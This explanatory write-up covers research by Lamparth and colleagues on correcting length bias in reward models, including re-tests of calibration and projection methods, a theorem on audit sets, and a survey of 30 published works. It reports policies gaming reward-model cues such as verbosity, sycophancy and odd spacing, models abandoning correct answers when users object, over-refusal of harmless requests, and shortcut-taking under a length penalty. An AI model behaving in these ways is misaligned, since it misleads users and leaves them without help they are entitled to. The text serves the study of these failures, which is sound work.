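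It is less certain that the pressure moved to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. A shift to confidence is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalizes hedges. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether confident wording earned the trained policies higher scores, or whether the penalized models refused more questions. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because accuracy at the strongest penalty has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

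The strongest penalty probably rewarded brevity rather than just cancelling a length bonus, because it made responses shorter than the starting model's. At 4 points, responses were about as long as the starting model's, and the signs of overconfidence had borderline statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a heavy length penalty can make responses worse in other ways, but weaker evidence that a mild one can. It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

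Lamparth and colleagues cite a related result by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that they refused too often. Miao and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

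### Length and sycophancy

The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training run. When a user questioned a correct answer, the models switched to a wrong one 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose, compared with 65% for the starting model. The starting model's rate was already so high that it may have had little room to rise.

Length and sycophancy are correlated in other data. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for the model and the post.

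Explaining what someone did wrong may take longer than reassuring them. If so, a length bonus slightly favours frank responses, and removing it could favour reassurance.

However, the link depends on how one measures sycophancy. An AI judge decided which responses were endorsements. When the researchers instead used each model's separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the writer was at fault, the difference shrank to 15 characters, which could be chance. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues reported that the link reversed when human and AI judges disagreed, but the current version of the paper leaves that result out.

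Exploiting one cue can also increase another. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became both more verbose and more sycophantic. A developer who removes a length bonus therefore has to measure sycophancy, because it is hard to predict whether it will rise or fall.

### Re-testing two published methods

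A correction can also fail because it removes the wrong correlation. In best-of-N selection, an evaluator compares only responses to the same prompt, but developers often measure length bias by pooling responses to many prompts.

Suppose a simple question has answers of 50 and 100 words that both score 1, and a complex question has answers of 200 and 250 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but across all four answers the longer ones score higher. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.012 points per word. Subtracting that line brings the correlation between length and score across the four answers to zero. It also makes the shorter answer win by 0.6 points on both questions, so the correction creates a bias toward short answers that the evaluator did not have.

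Something like this happened when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two methods that correct reward models for length. The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a curve to scores against length and subtracts it. The projection by Fein and colleagues removes a length direction from a reward model's activations. In the re-test, five reward models each picked the best of 64 responses for each of 512 general prompts and 807 school maths problems.

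On the general prompts, calibration cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations within prompts and how often an AI grader preferred the corrected model's picks to the original model's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate | After projection | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
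| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

After calibration, the correlation within prompts became stronger in three models and weaker in two. All three Skywork models went from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On the maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer responses. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on those problems also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

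The projection weakened the correlation in all five models on the general prompts, perhaps because Fein and colleagues found the length direction by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt.

Even the length correlation within prompts doesn't predict whether a correction will help. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's picks improved slightly after calibration, even though calibration gave it the strongest preference for short responses in the table. The projection removed most of AllenAI-Llama-8B's small length correlation, but its picks got worse by more than in any other case. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other cues in this test, so we can't tell whether overcorrection or bias substitution caused the decline.

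Most of these effects are small, and the re-test used a single untuned calibration setting. The original results were more favourable. According to Lamparth and colleagues, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained on calibrated scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher.

### Why an audit set can't settle the question

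Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better audit set isn't enough to solve this, even if it covers more cues and the true reward of every response in it is known. The same audit results can still be followed by four different outcomes.

Their proof keeps the evaluator, correction and audit set fixed and varies only the starting policy. The evaluator gives one point for each unit of length, of a second illegitimate cue, and of quality. These three properties are independent in the audit set, and the correction removes the points for length. The outcomes below use β = 1.

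| Starting policy | Correlation of length with the other cue | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other cue | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every possible score on the audit set is the same in all four cases because the audit set hasn't changed. An audit set only shows how an evaluator scores the responses in it, so it can't show which responses a policy will learn to write.

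Audits can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who optimized policies against ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. The reward models' audit scores (accuracy on RewardBench) helped predict the policies' results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

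The proof also depends on an audit set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If a developer draws the audit set from the starting policy and knows β, they can estimate the result of training by giving high-scoring responses more weight. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy produces responses that the starting policy almost never produced.

Audits based on rankings also don't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how much training changes a policy. Removing a cue usually changes that spread. If the scores end up closer together, the policy may change less for that reason alone, and a developer could mistake this for the removal of a bias.

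### How to test a removal

A matching theorem shows that a developer can always tell the outcomes apart by measuring true reward and every other illegitimate cue in both trained policies' responses. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also applies to DPO, because it requires only the two policies' responses. In practice, measuring quality and listing the cues is difficult.

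Lamparth and colleagues turn this into recommendations for anyone who publishes a removal method:

- Use the original and the corrected evaluator in best-of-N selection or a short training run, then compare quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.
- Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's own criteria.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
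- Fit the correction on at least two audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by AI.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction.
- If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues made the evaluator's score fall with length among short responses and rise with length among longer ones. The estimated reliance on length was −1.4 with an audit set of mostly short responses and +1.0 with one of average-length responses. Removing a negative reliance means adding a length bonus, so the same method raised quality with one audit set and lowered it with the other, even though the evaluator and starting policy were the same.

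If quality falls after a correction, testing weaker versions can help explain why. If removing half of the length bonus gives a better policy than removing none, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the cue probably carried useful information, and the developer should leave the cue uncorrected or find a way to reward that information directly.

Passing all these tests shows only that reliance on the measured cues did not change. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B often gives higher scores to responses with three spaces between words, so a policy trained on it could still learn to write that way. An automated search for biases can identify more such cues to test, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

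### Thirty published works

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on removing biases from reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing a side effect.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues both tested balanced training data, and a third work tested a length penalty for DPO. The other two concern the calibration and projection methods, which failed on some reward models in the re-test. Lamparth and Fein had themselves helped develop the projection method.

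Another twelve works reported better policies but didn't measure enough other cues. They include Kim and colleagues' edited pairs, Liu and colleagues' mixed pairs, and FiMi-RM, all described earlier. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure how removing the cue affected a policy's quality. None of the 30 works measured how confident a trained policy's responses sounded, although a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.

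All twelve works that reported better policies may have succeeded, since a lack of proof is not evidence of failure. Most of the 30 works also came out before anyone had proposed this standard.

*Patterning in Practice*, one of the undetermined works, contains a possible case of substitution. It gave less weight to training examples that seemed to teach a reward model surface cues, and the model's accuracy on one test of responses to harmless requests then fell by 44 percentage points. These examples included pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the retrained model came to favour short refusals. Lamparth and colleagues note that this could be substitution or the loss of useful information about length.

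No one seems to have replied directly to the paper or replicated its training run yet. The closest independent evidence is a LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths with a length penalty. The models took more shortcuts, though the researchers found none of the shortcuts too concerning.

As a side effect, the penalty made the models' reasoning more faithful on a test that adds hints to multiple-choice questions, and the models more often admitted using the hint when asked afterwards. Faithfulness improved even among reasoning texts of the same length, and the researchers can't yet explain why.
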